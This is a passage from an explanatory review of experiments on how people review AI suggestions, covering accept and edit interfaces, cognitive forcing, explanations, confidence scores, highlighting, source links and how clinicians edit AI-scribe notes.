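This limitation would be more serious for medical or social-care records. Faulty software often crashes or fails a test, but a note that omits an allergy may look normal for years. If a hospital counted corrections to signed notes, the number could fall as clinicians became busier, because they would read fewer notes closely and find fewer errors.

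## How do the accept, edit and reject steps shape what reviewers do?

Accepting a suggestion often takes one click, while correcting it takes thought and typing. Designers can make accepting slower or correcting easier. They can ask reviewers for a reason, make them wait, or hide the suggestion until they have given their own answer. Some of these steps reduce how many errors reviewers accept, but most take extra time or lead reviewers to reject more good suggestions.

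### Typing and pre-filled fields

People can be less willing to correct errors when doing so takes more work. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, people who had to type the right value let through slightly more wrong figures than people who only had to mark a figure as wrong.

A pre-filled field may also pull the final entry towards the machine's value. Dietvorst and colleagues provide indirect evidence in their follow-up study, in which 288 people forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. People who saw a statistical model's forecast before entering their own differed from it by an average of 8.2 percentiles, compared with 18.7 for people who entered theirs without seeing it.

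Moving toward the model's forecasts helped people in this case, because the model forecast better than most of them and seeing its forecasts kept them from making very large errors. A wrong value would presumably influence people in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the people who didn't see the forecasts had already chosen to have the model's forecasts determine their pay, so they had little reason to try hard. Both groups also had to enter a number themselves. A field that already holds the machine's value might influence reviewers more, because they can leave it unchanged.

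### Approving the whole or each part

Writing software often lists its proposed changes and gives users a single choice of whether to apply them all. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether it helps to make people decide on each change separately. The participants were students on a data science course at a US university.

The students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. A language model then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it, including four that were flawed by design. One flawed suggestion cited a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth proposed a structure that did not suit a proposal. The other four suggestions were sound. Students saw all eight at once, with a note that AI content can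 include mistakes.

One group of students could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. Another group had to accept or reject each one. Twenty students in each group accepted everything, which was 32% of the first group and 31% of the second. The twenty in the second group took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion.

With about 65 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. A software fault also prevented students in the first group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion. The result therefore applies only to students who accept everything, and separate decisions might still help more selective reviewers. But the result gives little reason to expect that hurried clinicians would read each paragraph of a clinical note because it had a tick box beside it.

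### Writing a reason

A third group of students had to write a brief reason each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion.

| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and written reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 19% | 14% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
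| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who wrote reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions of all four kinds, and the overall fall was statistically significant. They also rejected slightly fewer sound suggestions, but that difference was not significant. They were therefore better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, rather than just more suspicious. Treating the averages as if they came from a single reviewer gives a d′ of about 0.5 without reasons and 1.3 with them.

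The reasons students gave were often weak. Those who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others relied on a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always good, or repeated the benefits stated in the suggestion. Some students who rejected flawed suggestions wrote "Not really necessary" for every one.

Students also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Of those who rejected the fabricated theory, 24 said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory might be untrue. Reviewers who reject suggestions because they are inconvenient may also reject true ones.

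Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. The request for a reason might also have hinted that something was wrong, but then students would probably have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. It is also unclear whether the benefit would last. The students wrote eight reasons in a single ungraded class exercise, and a clinician who had to write dozens every day might soon start reusing a stock phrase.

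### Cognitive forcing

Asking for a written reason is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think before deciding. Checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine work on the same principle. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three other forms with 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

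| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-acceptance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so a simple button may work as well as a 30-second delay, but the groups were too small to establish this.

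Forcing did not improve performance overall. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% when there was a forcing step. The extra caution seems to have made them miss some correct answers, which cancelled out the gain on the AI's mistakes.

People also found the forcing versions more complex. On average, they trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, gave the forcing versions significantly lower ratings for trust and preference, even though their rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among people who scored low on the trait, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that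 forcing may widen the gap between the two groups, but the falls of 20 and 13 points are too close to show that it does.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on AI drafts. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if a key step changed, and the rest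 did both or neither.

According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions were the most effective way to reduce overreliance. However, people who answered them did significantly better than people who did the "what if" exercise, but not significantly better than people who did neither. The assumptions group also had the highest raw average accuracy, but in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions were associated with lower accuracy than no questions. The experiment therefore provides no firm evidence that either exercise helps people review drafts.

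Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but doing both did not make them significantly more accurate.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Having people answer first is the form of forcing that researchers have studied most closely with professionals. The luggage-screening experiments suggested that it can protect people who have little time to look. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested it without a countdown on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image. The other eight recorded their own decisions before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them.

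When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its assessment at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. To compare accuracy, the researchers looked at findings on which they expected experts to disagree least:

| | AI shown with the image | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

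Judging first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 91% and 90%, and the AI alone scored 94%.

The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Reviewing their decisions afterwards therefore did little to correct their mistakes. People may be reluctant to reopen a decision once they have made it, in which case judging first leads them to anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's.

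The order mattered less for serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they judged first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest this is because radiologists put more effort into critical diagnoses. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation.

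Judging first took no measurable extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But individual speeds varied so much that 19 people were too few to detect a modest difference. The radiologists who judged first also found the AI less useful.

Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with lay people. Asking for a first answer slightly improved predictions in one and made no detectable difference in the other.

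Judging before seeing the AI's suggestion would probably add more time with a draft note than with an X-ray. A radiologist has to reach a decision about each finding anyway, but a clinician who wrote a full note before seeing the scribe's version wouldn't need the scribe. Recording only a few facts first, such as the diagnosis and any change of drug, would take less time, but none of these experiments tested that.

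### What the steps cost

The proportion of wrong suggestions varied widely between these experiments, so their results are hard to compare directly. The table below applies the measured effects to 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong. The figures are only a rough guide because they assume that people would behave the same way when errors are this rare, which is doubtful.

| Step | Extra errors caught | Extra good suggestions lost | Extra time |
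|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason (Tao and colleagues) | 12 | no measurable increase | about 6 hours |
| Forcing step (Buçinca and colleagues) | about 10 | about 48 | about 8 hours for the 30-second wait |
| Own judgement first (Fogliato and colleagues) | 2 | 19 | none measured |

Asking for written reasons is assumed to add 22 seconds per suggestion, based on the students who did not accept everything. At that rate, catching each additional error takes about half an hour. That would be reasonable for a wrong drug dose but too long for a clumsy sentence, which is an argument for asking for reasons only where an error could do serious harm.

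Judging first loses between nine and ten good suggestions for each additional error it catches. On these figures, it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion is about ten times as harmful as losing a correct one. But the ratio comes from small differences, of two and four percentage points, so the true ratio could be very different.

### Being allowed to edit

Reviewers who can edit a suggestion may set a lower standard for accepting it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing short opinion pieces about whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, an AI that the researchers had set to argue for one side suggested the next words. The researchers interviewed 19 writers while replaying each person's session, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from a similar experiment, including some without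 AI.

Many interviewees treated suggestions as templates they could change later. One called them "more like a default". Interviewees often accepted text because they broadly agreed with it, or because it did not contradict what they had planned to say. One writer had intended to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Interviewees also favoured well-written suggestions, and some took good prose as a sign of expertise. Two said they read suggestions in full at first but later accepted them without finishing the sentence.

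The writers felt in control because they could always change the text, but their edits often left the main idea in place. One writer was unsure whether the benefits of social media outweighed the harms. When the AI suggested "overall, social media is good for society", this writer deleted only "overall".

In the logged sessions, writers with AI took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those without it. Reading and judging suggestions evidently took up much of the time the writers saved on typing.

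The study has no error count because an opinion piece has no correct answer. Accepting a suggestion because it loosely matches the reviewer's view is more dangerous in a factual record. A social worker might accept "the client is coping well with support" because it fits their general impression, even though nobody said it during the visit.

People may edit AI text less because it reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers with relevant expertise revised abstracts for a hypothetical conference. When they did not know who had written an abstract, they made fewer changes to AI-generated ones than to human-written ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. Telling them the source narrowed the gap, but mainly because they then changed the human-written abstracts less. Labelling a draft as AI-written may therefore do little to increase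 editing. The lighter editing may have been reasonable, though, since the source of an abstract made no difference to reviewers' decisions to accept it.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more likely to use a model's forecasts when they could edit them. When participants had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. The size of the permitted change made little difference in a second experiment, where 71% chose the model when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by up to two, compared with 47% when they could not change it.

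In a third experiment, researchers first assigned people a method for making ten forecasts. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts were later more confident in the model, relative to themselves, than those who could not. More of them also chose to use it without changes (30% against 12%). Feedback may explain part of this difference, because only people who could make adjustments saw how well their own judgement had worked.

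In the final round, participants who chose to adjust the model's forecasts freely were off by an average of 20.3 percentiles, while those who chose to leave them unchanged were off by 18.2.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, offer some evidence that people who can edit recommendations don't check them more carefully. In their online experiment, 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Some had to delegate the prediction completely, while others could monitor and adjust the recommendation. The option to adjust made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. But they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which made their decisions less accurate.

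So an edit button can raise trust without raising scrutiny, at least for numerical predictions. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the machine is, how much the reviewer knows, and whether the reviewer can examine the information behind the recommendation. On the last two points, a clinician who remembers the consultation has an advantage over participants in a forecasting experiment. Removing the edit button would still be a poor solution, because a clinician who found one wrong dose would have to accept or discard the whole note.

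## Do explanations, confidence scores and source links help reviewers find errors?

Designers can also show reviewers an explanation, a confidence score or links to sources beside each suggestion. Each of these could help reviewers find errors, but it could also just make the suggestion more convincing. In recent experiments, explanations have mostly made people accept more suggestions without helping them spot the wrong ones. Links to sources have helped more, although many people never open them.

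### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to let reviewers look for flaws in an AI's reasoning, but Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that they made people more likely to accept its recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people performed no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

A newer experiment found much the same with a language model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs and specifications, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

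| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Explanations raised overall accuracy from about 62% to 65%, but people would have scored 75% by following all of the AI's advice, so anything that made them follow it more would probably have raised their scores. People in both groups were poor at telling right advice from wrong, with a d′ of about 0.3.

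Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations and looked at them, but accepted about as many recommendations as before. The researchers concluded that people treated the explanation as reassurance rather than as evidence to weigh.

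No explanation format is best for everyone. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which a wrong AI suggestion contradicted a person's first answer. With text explanations, people who had no experience of AI switched to the suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. The experienced group switched more often with bar charts than with text, at 59.0%.

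Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. Suppose a draft gives a patient's daily dose as 40 milligrams. If the explanation is "20 milligrams, twice a day", the clinician only has to remember whether the patient takes the tablet once or twice a day. An explanation such as "the usual dose for this condition" wouldn't help, because it could be true even if the draft gives the wrong dose for this patient.

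An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with an AI's help. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradiction of this kind, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation.

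That is still a high rate for answers that contradicted themselves. The comparison is also rough, because the contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for only three of the 12 questions, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Reviewers can't count on finding contradictions in a clinical draft, since a note that wrongly records a splint may be internally consistent.

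### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to show reviewers which suggestions need the most attention. Developers can produce one for a language model by asking the model for a percentage, by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary, or by using the probability the model gave to each word in its answer.

These methods measure different things, and none directly measures whether a statement is true. For example, the probability of a word depends partly on how many other words would have fitted. A model might give "painful" a low probability because "sore" was just as likely. It might also give a wrong drug name a high probability because that name often appears in similar notes.

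A score can also be accurate on average but useless for choosing what to check. If 90% of a system's entries are right and it gives every entry a score of 90%, the scores do not help the reviewer find the wrong 10%.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty with showing no score. Their 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI whose answers were right half the time. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each argument for or against the answer, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

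| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | no significant change | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words shaded | 73.0% | no significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, and the increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Scores for each argument made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check them elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the diagram helped people judge the answer without outside sources. But accuracy did not improve, so the diagram may have replaced better checks.

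The scores were probably part of the problem. Language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and the researchers deliberately left the scores unadjusted. More accurate scores might have worked better, but the experiment is a fair test of what a reviewer would get from common methods.

Expressing doubt in words has a similar weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging led people to accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. Reviewers might therefore learn more from feedback on the errors they missed than from a confidence score, although they rarely get such feedback.

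### Highlighting doubtful passages

For a draft, it may be more useful to mark the passages most likely to be wrong. The best evidence comes from translators, who often edit machine translations as part of their job. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the translations, for example by negating a statement or changing a number.

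Some translators saw highlights on possible errors, while others worked without them. The highlights came from one of three sources: a model trained to find translation errors, the translation system's own uncertainty, or the edits that other translators had made to the same text. Most of these methods marked more than 62% of the planted errors, and translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those who did not.

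This is one of the few tests in which a display helped professionals correct more errors in running text. But it had only three translators per method in each language and only 13 planted errors. The method based on the system's own uncertainty marked all 13, which may overstate how well it detects errors. The researchers had inserted those errors by hand, so the system probably assigned them low probabilities. It would be less likely to do so for its own mistakes, since it had generated those words itself.

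The highlights did not consistently make translators faster. With highlights, translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text as without them, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. Most of the highlighted text needed no change, and translators left between 63% and 80% of it as it was. One complaint was that highlights were "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, even though the correction rates suggest they had.

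Some translators ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. A hurried reviewer might do the opposite and read only the highlighted text. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 100 errors and the software highlights 70 of them. A reviewer without highlights would catch 80. With highlights, the reviewer catches 90% of the marked errors, which is 63, and the total depends on how carefully they read the rest:

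| How the reviewer treats unmarked text | Marked errors caught, out of 70 | Unmarked errors caught, out of 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it as carefully as before (catches 80%) | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Skims it (catches 40%) | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Does not read it | 63 | 0 | 63 |

The highlights help only if the reviewer still catches at least 17 (57%) of the 30 unmarked errors. A reviewer who reads only the marked text would catch fewer errors than one with no highlights, and could catch at most the 70 that are marked.

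Many reviewers may already skip some text. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, users of generative AI reported checking an average of about 70% of the drafted content line by line. The survey could not establish whether they skipped the safest parts.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may reasonably assume that someone has checked the unmarked text. It also points out that methods that compare repeated answers give a very low uncertainty score to a mistake the model makes every time, because the answers agree. The errors left unmarked would then be the ones the model makes most consistently.

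Missing facts are a bigger problem, because there is no text to highlight. In Biro's test of AI scribes, 88 of the 127 errors were missing facts. A highlighter that marked 70% of the other 39 would have found about 27 errors, or 21% of the total. Software could instead compare the draft with the transcript and list what is missing, but this is hard to do reliably. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy for language models that overlook missing facts in clinical notes, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes. None made the models good enough to pick out individual faulty notes.

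### Links to the source

Reviewers can check a sentence against its linked source, but an explanation is more text from the same AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, so sceptical people may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

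The experiment with the question about Brazil tested links directly. Each of its 308 participants answered eight questions, and the AI was right on four of them. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
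| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, which is probably why people without links accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Links reversed this by making people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit when the AI was wrong.

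Links can't help much unless people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were still usually wrong too, but they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open more links. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so a link that nobody opens could also make a false statement in a draft more credible.

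Highlights can link parts of a single text. *HoT* (2025) tested answers with highlights on the facts taken from the question. The highlights helped 63 students check answers to arithmetic and reading problems faster, but also tended to make the students believe the answers were right.

These experiments used general questions, so they did not measure how many more errors a clinician would catch with links to a transcript or chart. There is reason to expect a larger benefit, because the transcript covers the consultation that the note describes and a link can open the exact passage. A link to a ten-page hospital letter would help less, because the clinician would still have to search it.

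A source link can also mislead if the passage it points to is too short. In the wrist consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb spica before deciding on a brace. If the sentence about the spica linked only to that suggestion, the link would seem to confirm the error. The reviewer would also need to see the next few lines.

A fact missing from the draft has no sentence there, so it has no source link. Designers could instead mark the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the draft refers to. A clinician might then notice an allergy that the draft left out, although they would also have to read through a lot of small talk.

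### Software that declines to answer

Software can also leave a field blank when its confidence is low. An AI scribe that could not determine which knee hurt would then prompt the clinician to enter it instead of picking one. A blank field is a stronger signal than a low confidence score because the reviewer can't accept a missing value.

Suppose software fills in 1,000 fields and gets 50 wrong. If it instead leaves 100 fields blank, including 30 it would have got wrong, the other 900 contain 20 errors and the error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%. But someone then has to fill in the 100 blanks, 70 of which the software would have got right. The software was also fairly sure of the 20 wrong answers that remain, and reviewers may pay less attention now that errors are rarer.

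When an AI withholds some suggestions, people may also treat the ones it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance problems. Participants answered each problem, saw an AI's response and could then change their answer. The AI advised one group on all eight problems but gave the other no advice on two. The researchers compared how often people adopted its advice on the last two problems, where both groups received advice.

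Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes declined to advise and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1% if the AI had sometimes declined and 73.4% if it had always advised, but that difference was not statistically significant. People's self-rated skill predicted how they responded, but their actual accuracy did not.

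The researchers think this happens because constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Self-rated experts who always received advice accepted less of it as the session went on, but those who had a break from it did not, and they also reported less mental effort. However, in the researchers' analysis, reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference, so most of it remains unexplained.

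This experiment did not test whether people would catch more errors, because the AI's advice was always sound. The researchers also chose at random which problems came without advice, whereas in practice software would withhold advice when its confidence was low. If experts then became more receptive to the advice they did get, they might accept some good suggestions they would otherwise have dismissed, but also more of the remaining wrong ones.

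### Several AIs that can disagree

Another way to reveal doubt is to show suggestions from several AIs so reviewers can see where they differ. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three and five AIs. Participants predicted either people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their date again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Participants answered first, then saw each AI's prediction and explanation, and could change their answer.

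On two of the three tasks, three AIs led to better decisions than one did. On the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

People responded very differently to three AIs when the AIs were unanimous than when they were split. The table shows how often people switched when the majority disagreed with their first answer. The last two columns give the rates of negative consultations.

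| Task | Wrong answer corrected: all three agree | Wrong answer corrected: two against one | Correct answer overturned: all three agree | Correct answer overturned: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When a single AI disagreed with the others, wrong advice overturned correct answers about half as often, but people also became much less willing to accept a correction. When five AIs split three to two, people ended up less confident and no more accurate than before they saw any advice.

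Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because these AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. Mishra and colleagues tested what happens when agreement doesn't predict accuracy. Some participants saw the overall advice on each car and two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

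People still took agreement as a sign that the advice was right. Those who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The display had a detectable effect on decisions only when the verdicts agreed, although the researchers had expected disagreement to make people more careful.

Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the advice's reliability. This would remove the false reassurance, but their experiment did not test whether the added wording makes people check more carefully.

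Agreement between AI scribes could be similarly misleading. Two scribes that work from the same poor recording may both transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty", and two models with similar training may fill a gap with the same plausible guess. Before showing reviewers that several systems agree, a hospital would need to know how often those systems make the same mistake.

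## How much of an AI-drafted medical text do clinicians change?

Most clinicians edit most of the notes that AI drafts for them, but how much they change varies widely. In one hospital system's pilot, some physicians changed about 2% of the words on average and others almost 70%. Most of the figures in this section come from real clinics, where nobody planted errors, so they measure how much clinicians changed, not how many mistakes they caught.

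### From the recording to the signature

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of Swedish clinics uses an ambient AI scribe. The clinician tells the patient about the software, gets their consent and picks a template for the type of visit. The software transcribes the conversation and drafts a note. The clinician can edit the draft by typing, dictating or telling the software what to change, before transferring it to the patient's record. The software enforces a review period before the transfer and restricts large blocks of unreviewed text.

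A different product, used at the University of California, Irvine, drafts up to four sections: the history of the illness, the physical exam, the test results, and the "assessment and plan" (the clinician's diagnosis and next steps). Clinicians can use some sections and write the others themselves. The review *For the record* cites a comparison of scribes in which a draft took about a minute to appear after a 15-minute consultation. In that comparison, most products then required the clinician to copy and paste the draft into the record.

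Software drafts replies to patients from the messages they send through the clinic's online portal, not from a recording. The clinician can send the draft, edit it, or ignore it and write their own. Clinicians can check a drafted note against a conversation they have just had, but they may need to look up the patient's history before they can check a reply.

### How many words change

The most detailed figures on word changes come from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

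Because of technical problems, the scribe's vendor could supply note-level figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes (13%). Of these, 935 came from family practice and internal medicine, so the median is weak evidence about other specialties. The physicians had also volunteered to use the scribe, and may edit differently from colleagues who hadn't.

The vendor calculated the 9% by counting every word that the physician added, deleted or replaced, and dividing the total by the length of the final note. The result is not exactly the share of the AI's words that physicians changed. If a physician adds 50 words to a 200-word draft and changes nothing else, the vendor's figure is 50 ÷ 250, or 20%, even though the physician keeps every word of the draft.

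Physicians also scored some drafts for errors, missing facts and bias, with 4 meaning no concerns:

| Specialty | Notes with editing data | Median share of words changed | Median quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 571 | 8.3% | 4.0 |
| Internal medicine | 364 | 9.5% | 4.0 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 21 | 34.4% | 4.0 |
| Paediatrics | 4 | 22.4% | 3.8 |

The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they assessed but edited more heavily than anyone else. There were only three of them, so this may reflect personal style. However, physicians across all specialties had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they scored, yet left only about 15% of notes unedited. Although the two figures cover different sets of notes, the gap suggests that physicians make many edits to drafts they consider safe.

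The Swedish clinics had a much higher share of drafts with no recorded edit, at 37% of 376,596. However, the researchers could see only what happened inside the scribe's software. A clinician might have accepted one of these drafts unchanged, edited it after moving it to the patient's record, or thrown it away, so the 37% is not an acceptance rate.

When clinicians edited a draft in the scribe's software, the median time from the first edit to the last was 93 seconds. This excludes reading before the first edit but includes interruptions. *For the record* notes that few studies measure editing effort, and gives an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulated consultations.

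The Irvine researchers compared drafts with the final text in the record, which avoids the Swedish study's limitation. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), they counted everyday and clinical terms in 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections. Both kinds of term fell by just under 30%, so clinicians were mainly shortening the drafts. Only about 1% of the everyday terms that disappeared were replaced with a clinical equivalent, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure".

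Cho and colleagues also sorted 207 clinicians by how heavily they edited. The 175 moderate editors left the number of everyday terms unchanged in 5.5% of sections, and the 28 heavy editors in 1.7%. The other four left it unchanged in every section. The average clinician therefore left at most about 7% of sections untouched.

Editing style did not differ significantly between specialties at Irvine, and Cho and colleagues concluded that individual clinicians differ more than specialties do. A hospital that looked only at its average would therefore miss the four clinicians who apparently changed almost nothing. They may have signed without reading, or used the scribe only for simple visits.

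### Cutting and adding

Clinicians at the Irvine health system cut more sentences than they added. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, matched sentences in 62,811 pairs of sections from that system. Clinicians dropped about 216,000 sentences, inserted 166,000 and revised 53,000. A heavily rewritten sentence counts as one dropped and one inserted, so some of the counted cuts are rewordings.

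Doctors in a Melbourne emergency department added 18,140 words to 248 AI scribe drafts and deleted only 2,274, according to *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026). The median draft had 168 words and the median final note had 203. Only 20 of the 63 doctors with access to the scribe used it during the four weeks of data collection.

The published totals are inconsistent, however. Doctors lengthened the notes from 44,589 words in the drafts to 54,140 in the final versions, so if they added 18,140 words, they must have deleted about 8,600. The ratio of added to deleted words may therefore be nearer two to one than eight to one.

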